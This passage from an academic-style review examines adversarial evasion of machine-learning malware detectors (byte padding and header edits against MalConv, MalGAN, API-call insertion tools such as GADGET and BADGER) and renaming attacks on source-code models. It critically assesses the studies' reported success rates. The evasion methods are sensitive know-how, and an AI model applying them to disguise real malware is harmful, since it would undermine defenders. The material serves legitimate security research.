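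The number of queries can matter more to a real attacker than the final success rate. A vendor may notice someone who submits hundreds of slightly different versions of the same app, and each submission gives the vendor a sample to study. An attack that needs fewer than ten queries is much less risky. But if the attacker has an offline copy of the scanner, the vendor may never see the queries.

### Testing detectors against several kinds of attack

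These studies used different apps, detectors and rules for success, so their percentages cannot be ranked against each other. *DeepTrust* (2025), which proposes a new Android detector, describes a shared benchmark called ELSA-RAMD, the basis of a competition at a 2025 machine-learning security conference. The benchmark has separate tracks for feature-space attacks, problem-space attacks and changes in the data over time. The same rules apply to all the apps in a track, which removes some of the differences that make the studies above hard to compare.

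In the feature-space track, the organisers measure how well a detector performs as the attacker makes more changes. The attacker knows which features the detector uses and how it converts its output into a verdict, and may query it without limit. The detectors use DREBIN's feature set, which had grown to 1,461,078 features in the benchmark's training data. *DeepTrust* treats this track as the worst case for evasion, which is reasonable if the permitted changes include every change that editing a real app could cause.

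The separate problem-space track remains useful because a detector hardened against altered feature vectors may still miss altered apps, as Berger and colleagues' tests showed. Attacks on real apps have also become more precise. Pierazzi and colleagues estimated the side effects of inserted code in a nearly empty app, where they can differ from those in the malware that receives the code. *DroidBreaker* instead tracks them in the app under attack.

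## What happens when a classifier reads compiled binary files?

Many detectors for Windows read the executable file itself, and MalConv takes its raw bytes as input. Each byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, but the number is a label rather than a quantity such as the brightness of a grey pixel. Changing a pixel's brightness from 116 to 117 makes it imperceptibly lighter. In the code of an Intel processor, the same change to a byte can turn an instruction that jumps if two values are equal into one that jumps if they are not. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, compare bytes to words, which also have no natural numerical distance between them.

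Most bytes also have to stay as they are, because one wrong byte can change an instruction or stop Windows from loading the file. Attackers therefore look for bytes that don't affect the program. Windows normally ignores data added after the end of the last section, and it uses almost nothing in a header left over from MS-DOS. Compilers also leave gaps between sections, because each section has to start at a multiple of a fixed size. If that size is 512 bytes, a section of 1,300 bytes takes up 1,536 bytes on disk and leaves 236 unused.

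### From a gradient to a byte

MalConv uses a table to convert each byte into eight numbers, called an embedding. A table lookup has no derivative, so the attacker cannot calculate how the score would change if a byte rose from 116 to 117. The attacker can calculate how the score depends on the eight numbers, but adjusting them with a gradient step rarely produces the embedding of a real byte.

One way to get back to a byte is to take a step and choose the nearest real byte. If $z$ is the current embedding, $g$ the gradient of the malware score, $\varepsilon$ the step size and $m_b$ the embedding of byte $b$, the choice is

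$$b^*=\arg\min_b\ \|m_b-(z-\varepsilon g)\|$$

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, the current byte were at (0, 0), and moving right lowered the score. Byte A is at (0.2, 0.5), byte B at (3, 0.1) and byte C at (−1, 0). After a step of 0.5 to the right, the nearest byte is still the original one, so the byte doesn't change. After a step of 2, the nearest byte is B. A small step can fail in the same way with DREBIN's zeros and ones, by rounding back to zero.

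*Adversarial Malware Binaries*, by Kolosnjaji and colleagues, uses a rule that does not depend on the step size. The attack draws a line from the current point in the direction that lowers the score, discards bytes that lie behind that point, and chooses the remaining byte closest to the line. In the example, it discards C and chooses B, which is 0.1 from the line, over A, which is 0.5 away. But B is far from the current point, and the gradient is only reliable nearby, so the change might not lower the score. The attack therefore recalculates the gradient and repeats the procedure.

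### Adding bytes to fool MalConv

Kolosnjaji and colleagues trained MalConv on half of a collection of 9,195 malicious and 4,000 benign files, and limited its input to one megabyte. They added up to 10,000 bytes to the end of each of 200 malicious files. The altered files evaded the network in 60% of cases, although the added bytes made up less than 1% of its input. Random bytes had little effect. The successful additions repeated a small group of byte values.

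The 60% figure may overstate the attack's effect. The network missed about 15% of malware even without an attack, and the 200 files were a random sample of those short enough to extend. If 15% of them had already gone undetected, the attack would have succeeded on about 53% of the rest.

Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, needed far fewer bytes. They added between 500 and 999, enough to complete the file's last window and fill one more window of 500. About 99% of the altered files evaded their version of MalConv, and longer additions did not help. They also placed the bytes in gaps inside the file. In a test on 223 malicious files, every addition that worked at the end of a file also worked when moved to the middle. An addition made for one file still worked 75% of the time when they copied it into another.

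Position matters so little because MalConv keeps only each filter's strongest response. An added window can raise that value but cannot lower it. Suppose a simplified network has two filters. The malicious code gives the first a value of 0.6, with a weight of +2, and the second has a value of 0.1, with a weight of −3. The score is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. If an added window raises the second value to 0.5, the score falls to 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. The network still detects the malicious pattern, but a benign one now outweighs it, as in attacks that add harmless features to Android apps.

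Kreuk and colleagues' training data may have made their network unusually easy to fool. The malware came from nine families and had its file headers removed. If the benign files still had theirs, the network could have learned to associate headers with benign software, which would not work in practice. They attacked the network with other malware that still had its headers.

### Where do added bytes matter?

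*Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, by Suciu and colleagues, tested whether such results hold for networks trained on more data. They attacked three versions of MalConv with a single gradient step, using 400 malicious files that each network had detected. The table shows the attack success rate for bytes added at the end:

| Bytes added | Trained on 8,598 files | Trained on 900,000 files | Trained on 12.5 million files |
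|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

More training data made the network more accurate but easier to attack. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network learns more about byte sequences, so a single gradient step is a better guide to which sequence to add. The attack probably failed on the smallest network because one step was too crude, and they expected recalculating the gradient after each change to work better.

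But they could not reproduce the 60% result. Their version of Kolosnjaji and colleagues' attack failed on every file, and some bytes kept cycling through the same values. One known difference is that their network padded short files with a special symbol, whereas the original used the byte 0. A success rate on "MalConv" therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained and implemented. The attacks also did not transfer well between the two larger networks. Of the files that fooled one, at most two in each test also fooled the other.

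Changing about 1,000 bytes in the gaps between sections fooled the largest network 27% of the time, compared with about 20% for adding a similar number at the end of the file. Bytes in the gaps had more effect because they share a window with existing content, so the attack does not have to fill a whole window itself. But files have only about 2,000 such bytes on average, and the attack's success rate never exceeded 28%. Adding bytes at the end is also limited, because some files are already too long for MalConv to read anything added, including 13% of a sample of 200 malicious files.

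The start of a file affects the classifier's output most. Kolosnjaji and colleagues found much larger gradients there than further on, partly because every file has a beginning but many are too short to have content at later positions. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) found that MalConv gives weight to parts of a file that are known to be useless for detecting malware. Changing a few bytes in one of these parts, the old MS-DOS header, let most of the tested files evade MalConv.

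Demetrio and colleagues later found ways to make more room near the start of the file. Their edits enlarge the old header or push the first section further back, then correct the file's internal table so that Windows can still find everything. Changing roughly 2% of the input bytes was enough to evade most of the detectors they tested. All the attacks worked well on MalConv, but only those that moved content worked well on another byte-level network, which combines patterns from neighbouring regions and takes account of where they occur. That network reads only the first 100 kilobytes, which may explain why attacks using bytes at the end failed, but not why changes within the existing header failed too. Demetrio and colleagues therefore suggest that taking account of position may make a network more robust.

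### Attacks without a gradient

Besides byte-level networks, some detectors for executables calculate features such as section names, imported functions and how often each byte occurs, then pass these to a set of decision trees. Trees have no useful gradient, so an attacker has to try edits and check the detector's output.

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to choose the edits. It could rename sections, add unused imports, pack the file or add bytes, with up to ten edits per file. It received a reward when the detector's verdict changed to benign and nothing otherwise. They trained it separately on four collections of malware and tested it on 200 new files from each:

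| Malware | Learned choice of edits | Random choice of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut, a virus family | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox, an advertising program | 19% | 18% |

With 200 files per collection, differences of one to three percentage points could easily be due to chance. The learned method usually needed fewer edits, but for three of the four collections both methods succeeded mainly by packing the file. The experiment therefore shows the detector's weakness on packed files more than the value of learning. The conditions also favoured the program, because it saw the same features as the detector.

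A genetic algorithm called GAMMA uses content from benign programs in place of random bytes. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) presents it as a search for the edits $t$ that minimise

$$f(\varphi(h(z,t)))+\lambda\,C(t)$$

Here $h(z,t)$ is the edited program, $f$ is the malware score, $C(t)$ is the number of added bytes and $\lambda$ is the penalty per added byte. Suppose adding 100,000 bytes lowers the score to 0.30, and adding 10,000 lowers it to 0.40. If $\lambda$ is one millionth, the totals are 0.40 and 0.41, so the larger addition gives the lower, better total. If $\lambda$ is two millionths, the totals are 0.50 and 0.42, so the smaller addition is better. The attacker needs the detector's scores for this but doesn't need to know its features or weights.

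GAMMA also fits the framework that Demetrio and colleagues use to describe attacks on Windows detectors. In this framework, each attack consists of a loss, a set of permitted edits and a method of searching among them, so researchers can change one part and keep the rest. For example, they searched the same edits first with a gradient and then with a genetic algorithm. Comparing attacks this way is fairer than comparing success rates from separate papers.

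### Did the altered files still run?

Most of these attacks rely on edits that, by design, should not change what the program does. Kolosnjaji and colleagues and Suciu and colleagues do not report running their altered files. Kreuk and colleagues compared graphs of the programs' behaviour before and after the change and found them identical, but do not say how many files they compared. Demetrio and colleagues used a Windows 10 virtual machine to develop and check their edits, but did not run every altered file.

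Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evading files from their mixed collection, expecting all of them to work, but only eight worked properly. Malware often uses the file format in unusual ways or breaks its rules in ways that Windows tolerates, so an editing tool that rebuilds the file can damage it. With only ten files tested, the true share of working ones could plausibly be between about 44% and 97%. The 24% evasion rate for mixed malware would then fall to between 11% and 23% for malware that still runs. The editing tool also left unusual section names in the files, which a defender could search for without machine learning. Anderson and colleagues report both problems and warn other researchers about them.

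Two later attacks, AIMED and AEG, run each new variant in a sandbox during the search and discard those that fail. This is the most direct check, but it slows every step and has the same weaknesses as other sandbox tests.

### Rewriting instructions

Adding bytes to unused space leaves the malicious code unchanged, and a defender can delete or ignore much of that space. In 2021, Lucas and colleagues rewrote the instructions instead. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, describes their two kinds of edit. The first changes code in place, for instance by replacing an instruction with an equivalent one or using a different register (a small storage slot in the processor). The second moves a piece of code elsewhere in the file and adds jumps to and from it.

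Each edit changes several bytes at once, so the attacker cannot choose bytes one by one. The white-box version tries a random edit and keeps it if the file's embeddings move in a direction that should lower the malware score. The black-box version queries the detector and keeps the edit only if the probability of "benign" rises. This kind of search tests edits one at a time, so it can miss useful combinations.

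Whether two instructions are equivalent depends on the code around them. In *Fool Me If You Can*, Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example that a program can set a register to zero by writing a zero into it or by combining it with itself through an "exclusive or". The second method also changes the processor's status flags, which a later instruction may read. A rewriting tool therefore has to work out which registers and flags the program still needs. Uhm and colleagues note that nobody has formally verified the established techniques for changing code in place, which Lucas and colleagues also used. Rewriting code leaves a defender less to strip away than adding bytes does, but a mistake is more likely to break the malware.

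### A transformer that reads control-flow graphs

Instead of individual bytes, detectors can also read a program's control-flow graph, which shows the order in which its parts can run. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs* (Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta, 2026) attacks such a detector. The detector records which functions call which others, turns the graph into a sequence of function names, and passes 16 of the calls to RoBERTa, a transformer designed for text. It was about 95% accurate on both a dataset of 9,579 files and one of 148,277.

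The attack uses integrated gradients, a method meant to explain a model's decisions, to estimate how much each piece of a function's name contributed to the verdict. Wheeler and colleagues added up the contributions for each name and replaced every name that pointed towards malware with a randomly generated one, as if the function came from an external library. They repeated this for up to five rounds on 2,500 malicious files.

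Their conclusion gives success rates of close to 100% for the small dataset and 94% for the large one. These figures leave out files in which no whole function name pointed towards malware, so the attack had nothing to replace. Across all files, the average success rate was 88% to 91% on the small dataset and 62% to 70% on the large one. In the best setting on the large dataset, the attack could alter about 1,800 of the 2,500 files, and about 1,750 of those evaded the detector, which is 97% of the altered files and 70% of the total.

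Wheeler and colleagues changed only the sequences of names and did not build or run an altered program, so theirs is a feature-space attack. They argue that an attacker could move the chosen functions into an external library, which is fairly simple with the source code but may break dependencies if there are many functions. Some names would be harder to replace, such as calls to standard Windows functions, which would need a new library that passes the calls on. Loading that library could add further calls to the graph, and a random library name might look suspicious. The success rate for real programs could therefore be lower.

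### Comparing compiled functions

Binary code similarity models judge whether two pieces of compiled code do the same thing. Analysts use them to find copies of a known security flaw or to group related malware. An attacker can try to make similar code look different, or different code look similar.

Uhm and colleagues tested six models with eight kinds of semantics-preserving transformation. They made 9,565 variants of 620 Linux binaries, about two thirds of them small command-line tools from one package. They tested each in-place transformation on sample code but did not prove that every variant was correct. The table shows recall, the share of truly similar pairs that a model recognises, before and after two kinds of change:

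| Model | What it reads | Instructions changed in place | Blocks of code reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | control-flow graph | 0.94 → 0.56 | 0.95 → 0.91 |
| Gemini | control-flow graph | 0.89 → 0.55 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Asm2Vec | instructions along random paths | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
| SAFE | sequence of instructions | 0.78 → 0.51 | 0.76 → 0.70 |
| Trex | instructions and short execution traces | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.86 |
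| BinShot | sequence of instructions | 0.95 → 0.27 | 0.97 → 0.04 |

BinShot is the most accurate model on unaltered code but nearly useless once someone reorders the blocks, because it has no information about how they connect. The graph models handle reordering well but are vulnerable to control-flow flattening, which makes one central switch decide which block runs next. Flattening cut Genius's recall from 0.95 to 0.28, while BinShot was relatively robust to this kind of obfuscation. An attacker who knows what input a model uses can therefore choose a suitable transformation without computing gradients. These variants are closer to ordinary obfuscation than to a targeted attack because the models' outputs did not guide the changes, and a search guided by a model might cause more errors.

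Uhm and colleagues did use such a search to make different functions look similar, with BinShot as the target. They added instructions at the start of a function, after a jump that skips them so that they never run. At each step, the search tried several instructions typical of the function being imitated and kept the one that most increased the similarity score. Across the ten functions they imitated, the success rate ranged from 61% to 98% with at most 20 added instructions, averaging about 79%. With up to 100, it was at least 98.9% for all ten.

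The same altered functions had less effect on the other models. Trex, which, like BinShot, builds on a language model, wrongly matched about 14% of the pairs on average, compared with about 3% for Genius. Some of these errors may be unrelated to the alterations, since the models also confuse some unaltered functions.

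## What happens when a classifier reads API calls?

Research papers use "API calls" for two inputs. One is the list of API functions that a file refers to, like the API features in DREBIN, and the other is the sequence of calls that a program makes while it runs. If a program makes a call 1,000 times instead of once, the sequence grows but the list doesn't change. An attacker can add functions to the list that the program never calls, but the program has to make any call added to the sequence when it runs.

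### MalGAN

In *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, Hu and Tan (2017) trained a neural network to choose which API features to add to malware. They described each program by 160 zeros and ones, one for each system API, but do not say whether these came from program files or recorded runs. Their attacker knows which features the detector uses and can see its verdicts, but knows nothing else about it.

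The method, MalGAN, adapts the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other that researchers had used mainly to create realistic images. In MalGAN, one network (the generator) alters malware, and the other (the substitute detector) imitates the detector under attack. The generator receives a malware vector $m$ and ten random numbers $z$, which allow it to produce several versions of the same malware. It outputs a vector $o$ of 160 values between 0 and 1. Values above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives a vector $o'$, and the altered malware is

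$$m'=m\ \text{OR}\ o'$$

Like most attacks on Android apps, MalGAN only adds features, so every feature the malware already had stays at 1. For example, if the malware's feature vector is $m$ = (1, 0, 0) and the generator outputs $o$ = (0.1, 0.8, 0.3), rounding $o$ gives $o'$ = (0, 1, 0), and adding those features to $m$ gives $m'$ = (1, 1, 0).

Rounding leaves no useful gradient, so during training the substitute detector receives the unrounded version $G(m,z)=\max(m,o)$, which is (1, 0.8, 0.3) in the example. Each training step then has three parts:

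- The real detector labels a batch of altered malware and a batch of benign programs.
- The substitute detector learns to reproduce those labels, even where they are wrong.
- The generator changes its weights to lower $L_G=\mathbb{E}\,[\log D(G(m,z))]$, where $D$ is the substitute's estimate of the probability that a program is malware.

Hu and Tan tested MalGAN against six detectors on 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malicious. Even when MalGAN and the detectors were trained on different programs, the detection rate on the test set fell from 92–95% to at most 2.1%. A gradient attack based on Grosse and colleagues' method, which used a surrogate network in place of the real detector, did much worse against a random forest, which still caught 91% of the altered test malware. Hu and Tan suggest that the altered malware soon became so different from the surrogate's training data that the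 surrogate no longer approximated the forest. MalGAN avoids this by retraining its surrogate on the generator's current output.

Retraining the random forest on MalGAN's output raised its detection rate to 100%. Hu and Tan then retrained MalGAN, and the rate fell to zero after one pass through the data. They repeated both steps ten times with the same result.

All of these results are for vectors, because Hu and Tan did not build any programs. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, object that MalGAN has no way to alter a program while preserving what it does. How serious this is depends on where the features came from. If they describe a list of functions in the file, an attacker could add unused functions to it, as Anderson and colleagues' program did. If they describe recorded calls, the malware would have to make every added call and still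 work. MalGAN also doesn't limit the number of additions.

Training MalGAN also takes many queries to the detector. In the experiment where MalGAN and the random forest shared training data, the generator learned from about 32,000 malicious programs, and the detection rate approached zero after about 40 passes. Testing one altered version of each program in each pass takes roughly 1.3 million queries. A real detector accepts programs, not vectors, so the attacker would have to build a program for every query. According to *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), a later version by Kawai and colleagues needs only one malware sample and does not assume that the generator and the detector use the same list of APIs.

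### A sequence of five calls

A recorded sequence is harder to edit than a list because later calls depend on earlier ones. Suppose a malicious program steals a file with five calls:

1. Open the file. Windows returns the number 7, which now stands for that file.
2. Read from 7.
3. Open a connection. Windows returns the number 9.
4. Send the data through 9.
5. Close 7.

The attacker cannot safely delete or reorder these calls without understanding the program, but can add others between them:

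| Added call | Position | Effect on the original calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the time | anywhere | none |
| Read zero bytes from 7 | between 1 and 2 | none |
| Read 100 bytes from 7 | between 1 and 2 | call 2 starts 100 bytes too late |
| Close 7 | between 1 and 2 | calls 2 and 5 fail |
| Read zero bytes from 7 | after 5 | none, but the added call fails |
| End the program | between 2 and 3 | calls 3 to 5 never happen |

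The same kind of call can be harmless or damaging depending on its arguments and position. The program must keep using the return values of its own calls. If an added call opens another file and Windows returns 8, the program must still use 7 in calls 2 and 5. An added call that fails does no damage, but it may be useless to the attacker, because some monitors record return values, which lets a detector ignore failed calls.

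Suppose a detector reads the sequence in separate windows of five calls and raises an alarm if a window contains a read followed by a send. The original program fits into one window, so the detector catches it. If the attacker adds two requests for the time after call 2, the first window contains *open, read, time, time, connect*, and the second starts with *send, close*. The program still steals the file, but no window contains both the read and the send. A detector that starts a new window at every call would still catch this version. The attacker would need to add a third call to keep the read and the send out of the same window.

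### Adding calls to real malware

Rosenberg and colleagues attacked detectors that read a program's API calls 140 at a time and flag the program if any group of 140 looks malicious. They started with 500,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, and ran each for two minutes in a sandbox that records 314 types of call. They discarded programs that seemed to check for a sandbox or that made 15 calls or fewer. The most accurate of their sequence-reading networks, an LSTM, classified 98.26% of the test programs correctly.

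The attacker first trains a surrogate, beginning with 70 recorded sequences. In each round, the target labels the sequences, the surrogate learns from the labels, and the attacker adds a slightly changed copy of every sequence. By the sixth and last round, the surrogate learns from 2,240 examples. The attacker then works through the malicious sequence one window at a time. In each window, the attacker chooses a random position and inserts the call that best follows the surrogate's gradient, repeating this until the target labels the window benign. Each insertion moves all the later calls in the window back one place, so the calculation has to include them. The last call moves into the next window, so the attacker cannot hide suspicious calls by pushing them out of the current window.

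The success rate was 99.99% against the LSTM and at least 93% against the other neural networks, but only about 70% against a linear support vector machine, logistic regression and one tree-based model. Evading the LSTM took about 1.7 added calls per program, calculated from the paper's figures of a 0.0017% increase in sequence length and an average of about 100,000 calls per program. A follow-up paper restates the increase as 0.017% and gives an average length of 10,000 calls, which produces the same result.

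Some of the success rates may be too high. Rosenberg and colleagues say they measured these rates on 18,000 detected programs, but the test set contained only 18,000 malicious programs, and none of the detectors was perfect. The overestimate would be small for the LSTM but could be larger for the support vector machine, which was only 86% accurate.

Unlike Hu and Tan, Rosenberg and colleagues built working programs. Their tool, GADGET, places a layer of code between the malware and Windows. This layer passes on the malware's own calls and adds the planned ones, with arguments chosen so that each added call succeeds but has no relevant effect. To check the results, they recorded each program's calls in the sandbox before and after the change. In all 18,000 programs, the original calls appeared in the same order with the same return values, and every added call succeeded. They also examined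 one sample of the WannaCry ransomware by hand and confirmed that the altered version still encrypted files.

This is a much stronger check than starting an app to see whether it crashes. But it covers only two minutes in one sandbox, and only malware that did not seem to detect the sandbox. Matching calls do not guarantee matching data, so the malware could send the wrong file without the comparison showing it. The attack also leaves the artifacts that Pierazzi and colleagues criticised.

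### Fewer queries, more calls

Training the surrogate takes many queries, which could cost money or attract attention if the detector is an online service. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues, 2018) introduces a tool, BADGER, that needs no surrogate. It starts by adding up to 70 calls to a window of 140. If the detector then labels the window benign, BADGER removes half of the added calls and queries the detector again. It keeps halving until the detector flags the program, then restores some of the calls. This takes far fewer queries than adding calls one by one and checking after each.

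The added calls can be random, or they can come from a generative network trained to imitate the sequences of benign programs. The table shows success rates against the LSTM with a limit of 200 queries:

| What the attacker sees | Random calls | Imitated benign calls |
|---|---|---|
| Only the verdict | 42% | 88% |
| The detector's score | 80% | 98% |

Imitating benign programs matters most when the attacker sees only the classifier's verdicts, because the attacker then has no other way to tell which added calls will help. An attacker who can see the classifier's score can keep the additions that lower it most and vary those again.

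With access only to the classifier's verdicts, BADGER needed an average of 143 queries per program, compared with 2,258 for the surrogate attack. Nearly all of those 2,258 queries appear to be used to label the surrogate's training examples, so an attacker who disguised 20 programs with the same surrogate would need fewer queries per program than with BADGER. Rosenberg and colleagues consider such reuse unrealistic because an attacker usually has only one program to disguise, but a group that releases many variants might well reuse a surrogate.

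BADGER also adds far more calls, lengthening the sequences by 22% for the LSTM. The extra calls slow the malware down, which matters for ransomware that has to encrypt files before anyone notices, and they may make the program's activity look unusual.

The attack might also work simply because the additions spread the malicious calls over more windows, as in the five-call example. Rosenberg and colleagues argue against this explanation because a detector with windows of 100 calls was nearly as accurate as one with windows of 140 (96.8% against 97.6%). A detector can also check each call's arguments to find calls that do nothing. Against such a detector, BADGER varied the arguments of its added calls and still succeeded 74% of the time, with at most 35 additions per window. Combining API calls with text strings from the file cut the success rate to 24%, but the rate returned to 90% when the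 attack altered the strings too.

Rosenberg and colleagues report no comparison of recorded behaviour for BADGER like the one for GADGET. They rely on its design, which excludes the two of 314 call types that they could not make harmless. One ends a process, and the other logs the user out or shuts down Windows.

*Tarallo* also attacks detectors that read API calls. Yet Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) write in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* that no effective manipulations are currently available for the behavioural part of a detector, and they attack only signatures and static models. They limited themselves to attacks that existing libraries support, so their statement probably reflects a lack of ready-made tools more than a lack of published attacks.

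### From the sandbox to users' machines

Malware has to act to do any damage, which might make its behaviour harder to disguise than a file's contents. In *The Curious Case of Machine Learning In Malware Detection*, Saad, Briguglio and Elmiligi (2019) expected dynamic analysis to be the future of malware detection. But most studies train and test behavioural detectors in a sandbox, while a detector on someone's computer has to classify programs by what they do there.

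Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured the difference. An anti-virus company had recorded about a million runs of some 26,000 programs on customers' Windows machines in 2018, while the customers used them normally. Kaya and colleagues compared these with records of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. The records list actions such as creating a file or starting a process, which are less detailed than individual API calls. The table gives the best detection rate among three kinds of model, at a false-positive rate of 1%:

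| Training records | Test records | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Same sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Users' machines | 17% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | 49.5% |

Nobody had altered the programs to fool these models. The test on users' machines included only about 400 malicious programs, all from one company's customers, so the exact rates are uncertain. They may also be slightly too high, because Kaya and colleagues used the test data to choose which trained models to report.

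Part of the gap arises because the company's software recorded only programs that its earlier checks could not classify, and these are harder to classify than the average sample in a public collection. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware families in the sandbox test to match the mix on users' machines, the detection rate fell from 93% to 63%, even though the records still came from the sandbox.

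The rest of the gap has to do with differences between machines. Kaya and colleagues compared records using a distance that is near 0 for almost identical records and near 1 for unrelated ones. For WannaCry, the average distance was 0.16 between runs in the same sandbox, 0.44 between runs on users' machines, and 0.67 between the two settings. Benign programs vary too. The launcher for the game platform Roblox downloaded files on some users' machines and apparently started a game on others, depending on what the user clicked. In one sandbox, it just created a log file and stopped.

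Models also learn quirks of the sandbox. One file name appeared in the records of 9% of the programs in a sandbox's training data, all of them malware. On users' machines, it appeared for only 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. Malware that detects a sandbox often quits early, so models learned to treat very short records as suspicious. On users' machines, however, short records were no more likely than other records to come from malware. Rosenberg and colleagues had excluded most malware that detects a sandbox from their data.

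Kaya and colleagues tried to correct for these problems. For the sandbox-trained model, they matched the malware families in the training data to those on users' machines and trained the model to treat two records of the same program alike. This raised its detection rate from 17% to 22%. For the model trained on records from users' machines, they also used paired records, but instead of matching families they gave uncertain programs graded labels based on how many anti-virus scanners flagged them. This raised its detection rate from 49.5% to 52%.

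These results weaken the claim that behaviour is harder to disguise than form, since at least half of this malware escaped the models without any disguise aimed at them. But they do not show that detectors should rely on files instead, because every malicious program in the test on users' machines had already got past the company's static checks, which makes the comparison unfair to behavioural detection. A fair test would run both kinds of detector on the same unfiltered programs. Kaya and colleagues could not do this because they lacked most of the program files.

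Variation between machines could also make attacks less reliable. GADGET selects the calls it adds to fit a sequence recorded in advance, but the malware may make different calls on a victim's computer. BADGER selects where to add calls while the program runs, so it depends less on that recording. Rosenberg and colleagues tested both attacks only on sandbox records, and their detectors may also be less accurate on users' machines.

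## What happens when a model reads source code?

Models that read source code are used for many tasks, whereas a malware detector has only one. They suggest names for functions, find security flaws, retrieve code that matches a description, identify a program's author or repair bugs. The code need not be malicious, and the person changing it may have good reasons. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) describes a programmer who disguises her style to hide her identity, and a malware developer who imitates an innocent programmer's style to shift the blame.

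An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. When a model has only two possible verdicts, as in malware detection, the two kinds of attack are the same. But code2vec, a model that suggests names for functions, chooses among about 200,000 names, and making it give some wrong name is much easier than making it give a specific one.

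### Which edits preserve behaviour?

A computer ignores most of what makes source code readable, so an attacker can change a lot without affecting what the program does. These are the most common edits:

| Edit | What stays the same | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | behaviour and the shape of the syntax tree | the new name clashes with an existing one |
| Declare an unused variable | behaviour and every original line | a clean-up tool deletes it |
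| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop | the steps and their order | a `continue` statement skips the line that advances the counter |
| Swap the branches of an if-statement and negate its condition | which code runs in each case | the negated condition is wrong in a rare case |
| Reorder independent statements | the final result | the statements depend on each other after all |
| Replace a library function with a similar one | the usual output | the two functions handle errors differently |

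Researchers have studied renaming the most. It needs little analysis of the program, and a single new name can change the code in many places.

### Following the gradient to a new name

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, used gradients to choose variable names. Names, like MalConv's bytes, have embeddings, and a gradient step rarely ends at a real one. Yefet and colleagues write the name as a list $v$ with one position for every name in the model's vocabulary, holding 1 for the current name and 0 for the rest. The loss $J$ for the answer that the attacker wants then has a derivative for each possible name $b$:

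$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v_b}=e_b^\top g$$

Here $e_b$ is the embedding of name $b$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding. The lower the dot product of $e_b$ and $g$, the more promising the name. Suppose $g$ = (−1, 0) and three names have the embeddings (0.2, 0.5), (3, 0.1) and (−1, 0). Their dot products with $g$ are −0.2, −3 and 1, so the attacker tries the second name. The attacker then runs the model on the renamed code and repeats the step if necessary.

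In one example, code2vec correctly predicted the name `sort` for a sorting function with a probability of 98.54%. After the attack renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted `contains`. Declaring an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` instead changed the prediction to `escape`.

Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph neural networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which fill a gap in a program by choosing among two to five variables. In one C# program, renaming a variable in a different method to `scsqbhj` made GGNN choose the wrong variable for the gap. The wrong variable had the right type, so the program would still compile, but with a bug. The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks, next to random names with the same number of attempts:

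| Model and edit | Gradient attack | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec, one variable renamed | 94% | 66% |
| code2vec, one unused variable added | 78% | 45% |
| GGNN, one variable renamed | 42% | 4% |
| GNN-FiLM, one variable renamed | 16% | 4% |

Renaming variables at random fooled code2vec two thirds of the time, which means much of its weakness does not depend on a carefully designed attack. For the graph networks, most of the attack's success depended on using the gradient. Targeted attacks on code2vec were less reliable, with success rates from 17% to 90% across ten target names. For four of the ten, choosing variable names that often accompanied the target in the training data worked better than using the gradient to choose them.

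### Has the correct answer stayed the same?

This function returns the largest number in a list:

```
def f(numbers):
    largest = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > largest:
            largest = n
    return largest
```

Renaming the variable `largest` to `count` doesn't change what the function does. A model that suggested naming the function `max` might now suggest `count`, which Yefet and colleagues would count as a successful attack. But a programmer reading quickly might make the same mistake. A careful one might infer that the list contains counts and suggest `highest_count`, a sensible name for the new version that would have been strange for the original. `max` is still right if a function's name should describe only the computation. But if the name should also describe the function's purpose, the attacker has changed some of the evidence for what it should be, because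 variable names indicate purpose.

Researchers could test this by asking one group of programmers to name the original code and another to name the renamed version. Suppose 90 out of 100 choose a name like `max` for the original, but only 60 out of 100 do so for the renamed version. A model whose answers change as often as the programmers' do is no more fragile than they are. Without such a comparison, success rates for naming attacks are hard to interpret.

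The problem is smaller for tasks where the code's behaviour determines the answer. A function with a security flaw has the same flaw after renaming, so a model that stops reporting it is wrong, even if the new names would also mislead a person. The same is true of filling a gap with the correct variable, and of clone detection if clones are defined as pieces of code that do the same job rather than code that looks similar.

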